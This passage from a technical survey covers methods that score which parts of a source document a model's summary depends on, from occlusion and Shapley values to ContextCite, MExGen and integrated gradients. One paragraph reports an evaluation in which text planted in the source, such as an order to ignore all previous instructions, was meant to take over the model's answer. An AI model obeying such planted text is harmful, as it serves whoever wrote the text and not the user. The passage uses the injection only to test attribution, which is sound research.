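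Later models may have memorised more. *Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (2023) measured how predictable XSum's articles and summaries were to several language models, compared with BBC articles from June 2023 that could not have been in their training data. It found significant memorisation in every model. This complicates repeating the ablation on XSum today, because a current model could do well without being given the source if the source was in its training data.

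### What a match without the source proves

When a version of the model without the source reproduces a word, the model did not need the source for that word, but the full summariser may still have used it. Xu and Durrett call the smaller input "sufficient (but perhaps not necessary)" and note that the full model might be doing something different internally.

In the warfarin example, a model without the record might well predict "5 mg" after "discharged on warfarin", because it is a common dose. The map would class "5" as language-model-like, but the full model could have copied the dose from the list of home medications. If it did, a clinician told that the word "did not depend on the record" would look for the error in the wrong place.

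Unlike removing the record, changing it can distinguish between these possibilities. If someone edits the home medications list to say 7.5 mg and the model gives "7.5" the highest probability, the model was using the list. If it still predicts "5", a learned tendency to predict that number is the better explanation.

Some evidence suggests that models often take information from a source even when they could have recalled it. *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024) studied models that answer questions with the help of retrieved passages. Interventions on the models' internal activity showed that Llama and Phi models drew mainly on the passage and made minimal use of stored knowledge. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) describes an even stronger effect from an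 earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues. When models that had answered a question correctly from memory were given an added passage, they disregarded the learned answer in over 60% of cases, even if the passage was irrelevant. Both results concern question answering, and summarisers may behave differently, but the results suggest that a model may use its memory differently when it has no source.

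A mismatch also needs careful interpretation. Summarisers are almost never trained on empty sources, so the prediction may change because the input is unusual rather than because information is missing. Xu and Durrett tested this by fine-tuning another copy of BART to write the reference summaries with nothing in the encoder, which made an empty source normal for that model. Its most likely token matched that of the ordinary summariser, run without the source, in 55% of cases.

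They consider this fairly high, and point out that we should expect the two models to disagree on source-dependent words, since both can only guess. That is reasonable, but a single overall figure can't show whether the disagreements are mostly on those words. If many were on predictable words, the map would be less trustworthy.

An empty source is an unusual input, and it probably makes one of the two main verdicts less reliable than the other. It is unlikely to make a model give "Khan" a probability of 0.99 by accident, so a match is good evidence that the model could predict the word without the source. But a malfunction like "Edible" looks the same on the map as real dependence on the source, so the 69.6% share is more likely to be too high than too low.

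Distances are also hard to interpret at the start of a summary. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) found that language models favour generally common words when the preceding text gives them little information, and do so less as coherent text accumulates. Without the source, a model has very little context for the first few words of a summary, so its predictions are little more than guesses based on word frequency. A large distance there shows that the source contributed something, but only compared with such a guess.

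One remedy is to replace the removed text with something plausible. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) does this for single prompt tokens. It averages the probability of the response over every token that could have stood in a given position, giving more weight to likelier replacements, so the model never receives an input with a gap. Averaging over every possible document is impossible, but a tester could substitute a few unrelated articles. If "Khan" kept its probability of 0.99 when the source was about coral reefs, an unfamiliar empty input could not explain it.

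### Current models with and without their source

The XSum shares were measured on a model released in 2019. To repeat the test on a decoder-only model, one would delete the document from the prompt but keep the instruction and the prefix. The model would then have the odd instruction to summarise a text that is missing.

Researchers now make this comparison mostly to improve what a model writes. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) runs a model with and without its context side by side, giving both runs the same prefix. At each step it measures the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions:

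$$JS(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

Comparing each list with their average $M$ solves the problem that Xu and Durrett had with KL. No token's probability in $M$ can be less than half its probability in $P$ or $Q$, so the logarithms can't grow without limit. With base-2 logarithms, the result lies between 0 and 1. The method takes a low value to mean that the context changed little. It also checks the gap between the two most likely tokens before relying on the run without context. *Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* had used a similar comparison in 2023 to find translated words that depended on earlier sentences, such as the French pronoun "elles" in place of "ils".

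*Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest recent counterpart to the map. The team measured how much of the preceding text a model needs to predict the next word in news articles, government reports, meeting transcripts and other texts. They lengthened the visible text step by step until the model's first choice was correct and at least 0.2 ahead of its second. With Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2 7B, 75% to 80% of the predictions needed at most the last 32 to 96 tokens, even in documents of up to 7,000 tokens.

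This is much higher than the 17.6% of words that BART could predict without the article, but the two figures measure different things. Vakilian and colleagues studied running text, where the preceding sentences usually introduce the topic, and they kept only the words that the model predicted correctly and confidently from the full text. Their test was also easier to pass, because the model only had to choose the right word. When they required all the probabilities to stay close to those from the full text, many more predictions needed most of the text.

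They also built a detector that could be useful for summaries. It compares the model's prediction from the last 32 tokens with its prediction from the full text, using the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. With a threshold of 0.6, it caught 80% to 90% of the words that needed more text and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the others. For an input of 6,000 tokens, it added 6% to 8% to the computing time. Once a summary is longer than 32 tokens, the last 32 tokens all come from the summary itself, so the test would remove the instruction and the start of the summary along with the source.

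Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) use source dependence in *TIAO* to decide which words a summarisation model should learn from. They had Qwen2.5-7B summarise CNN/DailyMail articles, then masked a random half of each article and recomputed the probability of each token in the same summary. They updated the model only on the 40% of tokens in each summary whose probabilities had changed most by their measure. UniEval, an automatic scorer, rated the resulting model's consistency with the source at 0.946, compared with 0.903 for standard training with the same kind of reward. However, UniEval also supplied the reward during training, so part of the gain may come from the model learning to produce what UniEval scores highly.

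Their measure of dependence has an odd feature. If $d$ is the target's log-probability with the masked article minus its log-probability with the full one, the score is

$$I = e^{d} - d - 1$$

This measure is positive whichever way the probability moves. A word that becomes ten times less likely after masking scores about 1.4, while one that becomes ten times more likely scores about 6.7, unless Li and colleagues' cap on extreme changes lowers the score. The measure can therefore rank a word highest when the article made that word less likely. That may be acceptable for training, where the reward also scores the summary separately, but it would be misleading to treat a high score as evidence that the article supports a word.

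*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) instead intervenes while the model is writing. It raises the scores of words that appear in the source, and raises them more when the model's predictions with and without the source differ more. On XSum, scaling the increase this way improved an automatic measure of factual consistency by only 0.5 to 1.8 points over using the same increase for every article. The gain may be small because the method measures the difference only once per summary, before the first word. Dependence on the source can change completely from one word to the next, as the "Sadiq Khan" example showed.

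None of these works sorts the words of a current model's summaries by generation mode, so there are no recent figures to compare with the XSum shares. Two studies of book summaries do show how much recent models can write from memory, but they compare whole summaries rather than single words.

Hicke, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Flows*, asked nine models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to summarise 150 novels. The models received either the full text or only the title and author. Another model then matched each summary sentence to the chapters it described. Summaries written with the full text skipped 27% of chapters, compared with 42% for those written without it. The share of sentences that matched no chapter was 5% with the text and 23% without it. The text helped, but more than three quarters of the sentences written without it still matched at least one chapter.

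These summaries shared little wording with the novels' Wikipedia summaries, so the models were not simply reciting those. Measuring shared wording is a common check for memorisation. *NexusSum* (2025) found that Mistral Large's summaries of books, films and television episodes shared at most 2% of their four-word sequences with the reference summaries, and concluded that contamination was negligible. This low overlap is good evidence that the model did not copy the references word for word. But a model that has learned a story well can retell it in new words, and may then depend on the source much less than the overlap suggests.

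In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 25 famous books, both from memory and from the full text. The same two models then judged the summaries and usually rated those based on the full text as more complete. For a few books, including *Ulysses* and *The Count of Monte Cristo*, the summaries from memory often won. The researchers instructed the models not to use prior knowledge when they had the text, but the comparison could not show whether the models used it anyway.

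A model's training can't supply a particular patient's allergies or test results, but it can supply the usual dose, the usual drug for a diagnosis or the usual follow-up. If the model produces the same word with and without the record, the result is hardest to interpret for these typical details, because a summary based on training and one based on the record will read the same whenever the patient is typical.

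## Scoring source text by removing parts of it

Occlusion, or leave-one-out, is the simplest way to find which part of the source a summary word depends on. It removes one part at a time and measures how far the word's probability falls. The scores are easy to interpret, but the method can miss information that appears twice in the source, and it is slow on long documents. Most other removal methods are meant to fix one of these two problems.

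### Removing one part at a time

Suppose someone divides the source into $n$ parts, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences. Let $x_i$ be 1 if part $i$ is present and 0 if it is missing, and let $f(x)$ be the model's score for the target word, such as its probability or log-probability. The occlusion score of part $i$ is

$$s_i = f(1,\dots,1) - f(1,\dots,0,\dots,1)$$

where the single 0 stands in position $i$. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, count $n+1$ runs of the model: one with the full source and one for each part. A 500-token article therefore takes 501 runs if the parts are tokens, but only 21 if they are 20 sentences. When the summary's original wording stays fixed, each run gives the probability of every token in it, so explaining the whole summary takes no more runs than explaining one word.

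Removing text can mean deleting or masking it. Xu and Durrett mask single tokens, because deleting them usually makes the sentence ungrammatical and BART was pretrained on text with many masks. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text. Both methods can give the model input unlike its training data, which can distort the scores.

### When the source repeats a fact

Suppose a medical record mentions diabetes in two lines, and either line is enough for the model to write "diabetes". To keep the arithmetic simple, let the word's probability be 1 if at least one line is present and 0 if both are missing:

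$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Removing the first line leaves the probability at 1, so that line's occlusion score is $1 - 1 = 0$. The second line also gets 0. Someone relying on these scores would conclude that neither line mattered, although the word disappears if both lines do. (A gradient measured at the full source would be 0 as well.)

Something similar happens with the word "Cameron" in the election summary. The top-ranked source token under occlusion is "minister", from "the prime minister". Xu and Durrett found that masking this token left the probability of "Cameron" at 0.99, but showing the model only this token raised the probability from 0.01 to 0.90. The token was nearly sufficient to produce the word but not necessary, presumably because other parts of the article also pointed to Cameron.

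### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. A part's Shapley value is the average amount it raises $f$ when the parts are added one at a time to an empty source, taken over all possible orders. In the diabetes example, whichever line is added first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each line comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.5.

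Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TokenShapley*, give the general formula, which in the notation used above is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\;\sum_{|S|=k-1}\frac{f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}$$

Here $S$ is a set of $k-1$ other parts, and $f(S)$ is the score when only those parts are present. Adding the first diabetes line to an empty source raises the probability by 1, and adding it to a source that contains only the second line raises the probability by 0, so its value is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1+0) = 0.5$. Occlusion measures only the second of these changes.

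Shapley values always add up to the total difference that the source makes, which is 1 in this example, but they do not show whether two lines repeat the same information or are both needed. If the model needed both lines to write "diabetes", each would again get a Shapley value of 0.5, while occlusion would give each of them 1. Looking at both kinds of score can therefore be useful.

The main obstacle to using Shapley values is the amount of computation, because calculating them exactly takes one model run for every possible subset of the source sentences, or $2^n$ runs for $n$ sentences. That is 32,768 runs for 15 sentences and about $3\times10^{29}$ for 98, so anyone who wants Shapley values for a real document has to approximate them.

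### Fitting a linear model to random removals

LIME (short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) removes random sets of parts and records the model's score each time. It then fits a linear model that predicts the score from which parts were present, and uses the weights of the linear model as attribution scores. Monteiro Paes and colleagues write the fit as

$$\min_{w}\;\sum_{j=1}^{m}\pi\big(x^{(j)}\big)\Big(w\cdot x^{(j)}-f\big(x^{(j)}\big)\Big)^2+\lambda R(w)$$

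where $x^{(j)}$ is the $j$-th altered source, $\pi$ sets how much each one counts, and $R$ is a penalty that keeps the weights under control. The number of runs, $m$, is up to the user. LIME's default is in the thousands, whatever the length of the text.

If all four versions of the diabetes record count equally and there is no penalty, the best linear fit with a constant term is $0.25 + 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$. Each line gets 0.5, as it did with Shapley values. The fit is only approximate, predicting 1.25 with both lines and 0.25 with neither, when the true values are 1 and 0.

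| Method | Runs for $n$ parts | Runs for 98 sentences | Score of each diabetes line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | $n+1$ | 99 | 0 |
| LIME | Chosen by the user | Thousands by default | 0.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | $2^n$ | About $3\times10^{29}$ | 0.5 |

### ContextCite

ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, resembles LIME but needs far fewer runs. To explain a statement in a summary, it goes through these steps:

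1. Split the source into sentences.
2. Pick a random subset of the sentences, with every subset equally likely, and delete the rest.
3. Run the model on the remaining text and record the probability $p$ of the original statement, keeping the instruction and the earlier part of the summary fixed.
4. Convert this probability to $g = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are enough runs, for example 32.
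6. Fit a sparse linear model to the results and use each sentence's weight as its score.

Step 4 is there because a probability must lie between 0 and 1, while the predictions of a linear model can take any value. The converted value $g$ has no such limits. The fit in step 6 uses a standard technique called LASSO, which minimises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(g_j - b - w\cdot v_j\big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}|w_i|$$

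where $v_j$ records which sentences were present in run $j$ and $b$ is a constant. The second term pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few sentences matter, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that to be true of summaries that Llama-3-8B wrote of CNN/DailyMail articles. Even for long articles, there were usually few sentences whose removal changed a statement's probability by a factor of two or more.

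In one ContextCite example, Llama-3-8B answers a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite explains the answer with 32 runs, a third of what occlusion would need. Without the sparsity penalty, 32 results could not determine 98 weights. Two sentences are mainly responsible for the answer, and removing both changes $g$ by about the sum of the changes from removing each one, so a linear model describes the answer well.

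Repeated facts do not add up in this way, but ContextCite can still detect them. Each sentence is missing from about half of the runs, so any two sentences are both missing from about a quarter, or eight of 32. The word "diabetes" would disappear in those runs.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to test attribution scores. The top-$k$ log-probability drop measures how much less likely the original statement becomes after they delete the $k$ highest-scoring sentences:

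$$\log p(\text{statement}\mid\text{source}) - \log p(\text{statement}\mid\text{source without the top } k)$$

No method can beat leave-one-out on this measure when $k$ is 1, because leave-one-out tries every sentence and finds the largest single drop. It can lose this advantage when $k$ is larger, since two sentences that repeat each other both score 0 and may not reach the top of the list.

The linear datamodeling score tests all the sentence scores instead of just the highest. Random sets of sentences are deleted, and for each deletion the scores of the remaining sentences are added up. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities after each deletion. A value of 1 would mean that the sums put all the deletions in the right order.

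The ContextCite paper tests the method on two question-answering datasets and on CNN/DailyMail, using up to 1,000 examples from each. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention weights and a measure of text similarity. Attention came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, also a small model, so a good result for attention on one model may not carry over to another.

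Both measures delete sentences, as ContextCite does to learn its weights, so they probably favour it. Another test avoids some of this circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid text in the source that was meant to take over the model's answer, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions. ContextCite ranked the hidden text as the most influential part of the source in over 95% of cases. This is good evidence that it can find a strong cause in one place, but ordinary summary sentences often have weaker and more scattered causes.

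### Explaining a summary from text alone

ContextCite needs the probability of the original statement. MExGen, the method of Monteiro Paes and colleagues, can instead compare the summaries that the model writes with and without part of the source. A function that turns this comparison into a number is a "scalarizer". They tried several:

- the similarity of the two summaries' embeddings (vectors that represent their meaning);
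- BERTScore, which compares the vectors of individual tokens;
- BARTScore, the probability that a separate model would write the original summary when given the new one;
- the odds, according to a language-inference model, that one summary implies the other.

When the model does report probabilities, MExGen can use the average log-probability of the original summary's tokens instead.

The choice of scalarizer affects which parts of the source score highest. For DistilBART, a smaller version of BART, on XSum, BERTScore and embedding similarity ranked the parts in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. Their correlation with the log-probability ranking was lower, at 0.58, and BARTScore's was 0.43. An explanation based on comparing texts can therefore be useful even when it differs from one based on log-probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues recommend log-probabilities where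 they are available, because explanations based on them did well under every scalarizer used for testing. BERTScore was the closest substitute.

Users with text-only access also have to allow for random variation. If a model draws its words at random, the summary may change even when nothing has been removed from the source. Summarising the full source several times first helps users judge how large a change has to be to be meaningful.

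MExGen limits the number of runs by starting with large parts and splitting only the important ones. It first scores whole sentences and rescales the scores to the range −1 to 1. It then splits the few highest-scoring sentences above a threshold into phrases and scores everything again. For an article of 30 sentences with six phrases each, scoring every phrase separately would involve 180 parts. Splitting only the top three sentences involves 30 parts in the first round and 45 in the second (27 whole sentences and 18 phrases).

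In an XSum example about a police search, the top phrases included "further skeletal remains", which the summary closely paraphrased, and "M54", a British road that the summary called a "motorway". A search for matching words would have missed the second connection.

There are three versions of MExGen, which differ in how they score the parts:

- The leave-one-out version removes one part at a time.
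- C-LIME fits a linear model as LIME does, but removes only a few parts at once and uses about 5 or 10 runs per part.
- L-SHAP approximates Shapley values by removing only parts that are near the one it is scoring. Monteiro Paes and colleagues define "near" as within a fixed number of parts on either side, so the number of runs grows in proportion to the length of the source.

These shortcuts bring back some of the trouble with repeated facts. If the two diabetes lines are far apart in the record, L-SHAP never removes them together and gives both a score of 0. C-LIME can remove them together but seldom does, because a record of 50 sentences has 1,225 possible pairs and only one contains both diabetes lines.

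### How well MExGen did

To compare the methods, Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the highest-ranked text first, up to 20% of the source's tokens, and plotted how far the output moved from the original summary. The area under this curve is larger when a method ranks the most influential text highest. They compared MExGen with PartitionSHAP, the default text method in the SHAP software library. PartitionSHAP divides the source into spans of tokens and gives every token in a span the same score. *Text to Text Explanation*, an example in SHAP's documentation, applies SHAP to DistilBART on XSum. It uses the model's own log-odds or, for a model that returns only text, approximates them with a text-similarity model.

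| Collection | Summariser | C-LIME | L-SHAP | Leave-one-out | PartitionSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | DistilBART | 13.6 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| XSum | Flan-UL2 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 16.7 | 13.7 |
| XSum | Llama-3-8B | 22.4 | 22.2 | 22.1 | 20.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | DistilBART | 13.5 | 14.7 | 13.2 | 9.7 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Flan-UL2 | 32.1 | 32.0 | 32.1 | 33.2 |
| CNN/DailyMail | Llama-3-8B | 26.4 | 26.3 | 26.1 | 22.1 |

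The figures can be compared only within a row or between rows for the same summariser, because the DistilBART results use log-probabilities and the others use a text comparison. MExGen did better in every row except Flan-UL2 on CNN/DailyMail. Even there, its curve was higher for the first 5% of tokens, which a reader is most likely to look at.

The leave-one-out version was never more than 1.5 points behind the best version of MExGen, so the more elaborate scoring gained little for these news articles. Monteiro Paes and colleagues also compared C-LIME with a standard version of LIME on DistilBART and XSum, giving both the same parts and the same number of runs. C-LIME was clearly better, which suggests that removing only a few parts at a time helps.

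That result seems to conflict with the success of ContextCite, which removes about half the source in every run. The difference may come from the tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed at most a fifth of the source, so their test favours methods that accurately measure the effects of small removals. One of the two measures used to test ContextCite relies on random deletions like those ContextCite learns from. Neither team tested the other's method, so these results do not show which is better.

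### Asking the model to explain itself

Asking the model which parts of the source it used would take much less computation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tried this with DeepSeek-V3 and the smaller Granite-3.3-8B. They numbered the parts of each article and asked the model to rank them by importance to its summary.

With log-probabilities, C-LIME scored 18.9 for Granite on XSum, and the model's own ranking scored 9.5. On CNN/DailyMail the figures were 17.3 and 7.1. The gap was smaller when both rankings were scored with BARTScore. It was smaller again for DeepSeek-V3 on CNN/DailyMail, where C-LIME scored 14.1 and both the model's own ranking and leave-one-out scored 13.5. The larger model may be better at ranking parts of the source, in which case current models could do better still. A model's own ranking is still newly generated text, so someone would have to check it by removing parts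 of the source.

### What practitioners preferred

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed explanations to 88 people at a large technology company who described themselves as machine-learning practitioners working with language models. The participants saw DistilBART summaries of XSum articles, with the influential parts of each article highlighted in colour. They compared pairs of explanations and chose the one that seemed to better explain how the model had produced the summary.

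This was the BERTScore version for 57% of participants and the log-probability version for 35%. When asked which they preferred, 64% chose BERTScore and 31% chose log-probability. Participants also rated C-LIME above L-SHAP, although the two had performed almost equally in the automated tests. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found no significant preference between highlighting whole sentences and highlighting a mixture of sentences and phrases.

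Monteiro Paes and colleagues take this as a sign that text-only access may sometimes be no disadvantage, but the study measured only what people believed about the explanations. The participants could not see what had influenced DistilBART, so they may have favoured highlights that looked sensible. BERTScore measures changes in meaning, which could make its highlights look more sensible without making them more faithful. The study is useful evidence about how to display explanations, but it should not be used to decide which scores to trust.

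### Reducing the cost

To score single tokens faster, Xu and Durrett reused their test of one sentence at a time to pick the two sentences that gave the target word the highest probability, then applied occlusion only to the tokens in those sentences. This cut the running time by 97%.

The shortcut did not make the scores worse. When Xu and Durrett showed the model only the eight top-ranked tokens, the negative log-likelihood of the target (lower is better) was 2.71 with the shortcut and 2.84 with full occlusion. The shortcut should also handle the two diabetes lines, because each does well when tested alone. But it explains a word from one sentence at a time, so it misses sentence fusion, in which a word draws on several sentences together.

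AttriBoT, the system of Liu and colleagues, speeds up leave-one-out for large models in four ways:

- It reuses earlier calculations. In a decoder-only model, the vectors for a token depend only on the text before it, so removing a sentence affects only what comes after. In theory this halves the work, and in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast. It would not work for BART's encoder, where each vector depends on the whole source.
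- It scores paragraphs first and then scores sentences only in the best paragraphs.
- It uses a smaller model from the same family in place of the large one. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from a 70-billion-parameter one. Even a model with 1 billion parameters reached 0.88.
- It can use the small model only to discard unimportant text, and then score the rest with the large model.

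Combining these made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast. Explaining a response then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it. With the same computing time, AttriBoT also reproduced the large model's leave-one-out scores better than ContextCite did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to ContextCite, which does not try to reproduce those scores.

Liu and colleagues tested AttriBoT only on question answering, where the answer often depends on one or two passages, but a summary may draw on many more. The paragraph step also relies on the assumption that the effect of removing a paragraph is close to the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences. The two had a correlation of 0.97 in their data, but the assumption fails for repeated facts. If the two diabetes lines are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph alone changes nothing, and AttriBoT may discard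 both before it scores any sentences.

TokenShapley reduces computation in a different way, by calculating exact Shapley values for a much simpler model. Xiao and colleagues store each source token with a vector representing the words before it. To explain a summary token, they look for places in the source where the preceding words have a similar vector, and check whether the same token comes next. The Shapley values measure how much each stored token helps this nearest-neighbour search predict the right token. The calculation time grows at most with the square of the number of source tokens, instead of doubling with each additional token.

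They compared it with ContextCite on 1,000 CNN/DailyMail articles, measuring how far the log-probability of the summary fell when they removed the top-ranked sentences:

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 8 runs | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| TokenShapley | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 64 runs | 1.38 | 1.48 |

TokenShapley did well for a method that never runs the summariser on an altered source, but for the same reason its scores describe the nearest-neighbour search rather than the summariser. It also depends on finding the same token in the source, which suits names, dates and doses but would not connect "MI" in a record with "heart attack" in the summary.

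### Training a substitute for a black-box model

When a model returns only text, testing each removal requires generating another summary. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) instead collect 20,000 responses from the target model in advance. They train a small network to score how well a prompt and a response fit together by comparing real pairs with mismatched ones. They then train a second network to select prompt sentences so that the selected sentences fit a chosen response sentence well and the remaining ones fit it poorly. After this training, explaining a response requires no further calls to the target model.

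Rezaee and colleagues calculate that this makes up for its upfront computation after 20 prompts, compared with a version of LIME that makes 1,000 calls per prompt. Their prompts average about 15 sentences, for which C-LIME would need about 75 to 150 calls and leave-one-out would need 16. Compared with those methods, making up for the upfront computation would take between about 130 and 1,250 prompts.

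The savings also come with some loss of quality. In the evaluation, models wrote short biographies from lists of facts. The test checked whether a sentence of the biography survived when the model saw only the selected facts, and whether it still survived when those facts were removed. The score is the first result minus the second, so higher is better. When language inference was used to judge survival, the trained network scored 0.108 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.228 for Gemma 2 9B, while a text-only version of LIME scored 0.131 and 0.250. LIME's lead was much larger on the two other measures.

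The same experiment gives mixed evidence about self-explanation. Llama's self-explanations scored only 0.066 on the language inference measure, but Gemma's scored 0.289, higher than any other black-box method for that model. Both models' self-explanations scored poorly on the other two measures.

The network learns which sentences usually go together, so it may also miss unusual errors. For example, it could learn that a line about a patient's heart attack tends to produce a summary sentence about a heart attack. It is less likely to detect the rare case where that sentence came from a line about the patient's father. Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal, and did not test it on document summaries.

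### Choosing a method

The best choice depends mainly on whether the model reports probabilities for a fixed summary, how long the source is, and how small the parts need to be.

| Access | Source and parts | Suggested method | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | Short source, by sentence | Leave-one-out | One run per sentence, plus one |
| Probabilities | Long or repetitive source, by sentence | ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs |
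| Probabilities | One summary word, by token | Sentence-first occlusion | One short run per sentence, then one per token in two sentences |
| Model weights | Very long source, large model | AttriBoT | Up to 300 times less than leave-one-out |
| Text only | A few documents, by sentence and phrase | MExGen with C-LIME and BERTScore | 5 to 10 new summaries per part |
| Text only | Thousands of similar documents | A trained substitute, after testing it on that task | About 20,000 responses in advance |

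Leave-one-out is risky by itself for medical records, which often repeat the same diagnosis or medication in several notes. A sensible precaution is to remove all the lines that mention the item at once and see whether the word disappears from the summary. If it does, although removing any single line had no effect, the remaining lines were supplying the same information each time.

Sentences are usually the best parts to start with because they need fewer runs than tokens and are easier for a reader to check. Smaller parts are worth the extra runs when the details matter. For example, a sentence-level score for "INR 4.2, warfarin reduced to 3 mg" could not show whether the model had used the drug's name, the test result or the new dose.

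## Scoring source tokens with gradients and attention

Removal methods rerun the model for every altered source, whereas a gradient method can score all the source tokens with one forward and one backward pass through the network. Attention weights require even less extra computation, because the model already computes them while it writes the summary. But neither kind of score directly measures what happens when a piece of text is removed.

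### From plain gradients to integrated gradients

As with occlusion, let $f$ be the model's score for the target word and let $x_i$ be 1 if part $i$ of the source is present and 0 if it is missing. Gradients also require values in between, so $x_i$ can now be 0.5. The simplest gradient score is

$$\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

which measures how quickly $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, also describes input times gradient:

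$$x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This estimates how far $f$ would fall if $x_i$ went to zero. If $f$ were linear, the estimate would equal the occlusion score exactly.

Both scores fail on the record that mentions diabetes twice, where either line is enough and $f = \min(1, x_1 + x_2)$. With both lines present, slightly weakening one leaves $f$ at 1, so the gradient and input times gradient are both 0 for each line, a problem called saturation.

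Sundararajan, Taly and Yan addressed it with integrated gradients, which they introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "no information", and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$. It adds up the gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

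In the diabetes example, the baseline is a record with neither line. At a point $\alpha$ along the path, both lines are present at strength $\alpha$, so $f = \min(1, 2\alpha)$. Each line has a gradient of 1 until $\alpha$ reaches 0.5 and a gradient of 0 after that. Each therefore gets a score of 0.5, the same as its Shapley value.

If the model needed both lines, $f$ would be $\max(0, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. The gradients would be 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each line would again get 0.5, as with Shapley values. Input times gradient would give each line 1, as occlusion does.

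### Completeness and the number of steps

The two scores of 0.5 add up to 1, which is the full difference between having both lines and having neither. This property is called completeness:

$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

A computer approximates the integral with an average over $n$ points on the path. With five evenly spaced points in the diabetes example, at $\alpha$ = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, the gradient is 1 at two of them, so each line gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8. With 51 points, each line gets about 0.49. The gap between the total and the true difference is the completeness residual. Bau Lab estimates that integrated gradients takes roughly 50 to 300 passes through the model.

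Completeness alone is a weak requirement, since a method that gave the whole difference to the first word of every document would satisfy it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists further conditions, including that an input with no effect on $f$ must get a score of 0 and that two networks computing the same function must get the same scores. Together with a few others, these conditions single out integrated gradients along a straight line. But the proofs fix the class of methods and the path in advance, so they do not show that a straight line is the best path for text.

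### Choosing a baseline for text

A real model receives each token as an embedding, a vector that may have thousands of components, rather than as a 0 or a 1, so someone has to choose a vector to represent missing text. Sundararajan and colleagues suggested a vector of zeros, and Nguyen used one too. Xu and Durrett typically replaced every source token with BART's mask token. Bau Lab also lists padding tokens, the average embedding and unrelated text.

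The choice of baseline determines what the attribution explains. Suppose we want to explain the "5" in the summary's "discharged on warfarin 5 mg", and the baseline is the same record with "5" changed to "3" in the home medications list. Every other token is the same in both records, so its $x_i - x'_i$ is 0 and the dose gets all the attribution. If the baseline were made of mask tokens instead, the attribution would be shared among the dose, the drug's name and the rest of the record.

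Nguyen held the prefix fixed by using the real embeddings of the model's own earlier tokens in the baseline. Because those tokens never changed, they received scores of exactly zero.

Another difficulty is that the path passes through vectors that match no word. The model never saw the vector halfway between a mask and "warfarin" in training, yet the gradient there counts as much as any other. Nguyen cites two methods, Discretized Integrated Gradients and Sequential Integrated Gradients, that follow different paths and produce different scores. Bau Lab describes a 2024 variant that stays closer to the embeddings of real words and did better than the standard method on sentiment and question-answering tasks.

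The method gives a score to every component of every embedding, but readers want one score per token. Adding these scores for each token preserves completeness and the sign of the result. Taking the length of the vector of scores loses both and can change the ranking. For example, a token with component scores of 0.5 and −0.3 has a sum of 0.2 and a length of 0.58, while one with scores of 0.25 and 0.05 has a higher sum, 0.3, but a shorter length, about 0.25.

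Xu and Durrett ranked sentences by the average score of their tokens. Averaging stops long sentences from scoring highly merely because they contain more tokens, but it can dilute the score of a single decisive word in a long sentence.

In a comparison of attribution methods on the source-dependent words of XSum summaries, integrated gradients did best overall and input times gradient came close. Saturation may therefore be less of a problem for BART on news articles than the diabetes example suggests, or gradients may still be useful when the output is only partly saturated.

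### When integrated gradients does not add up

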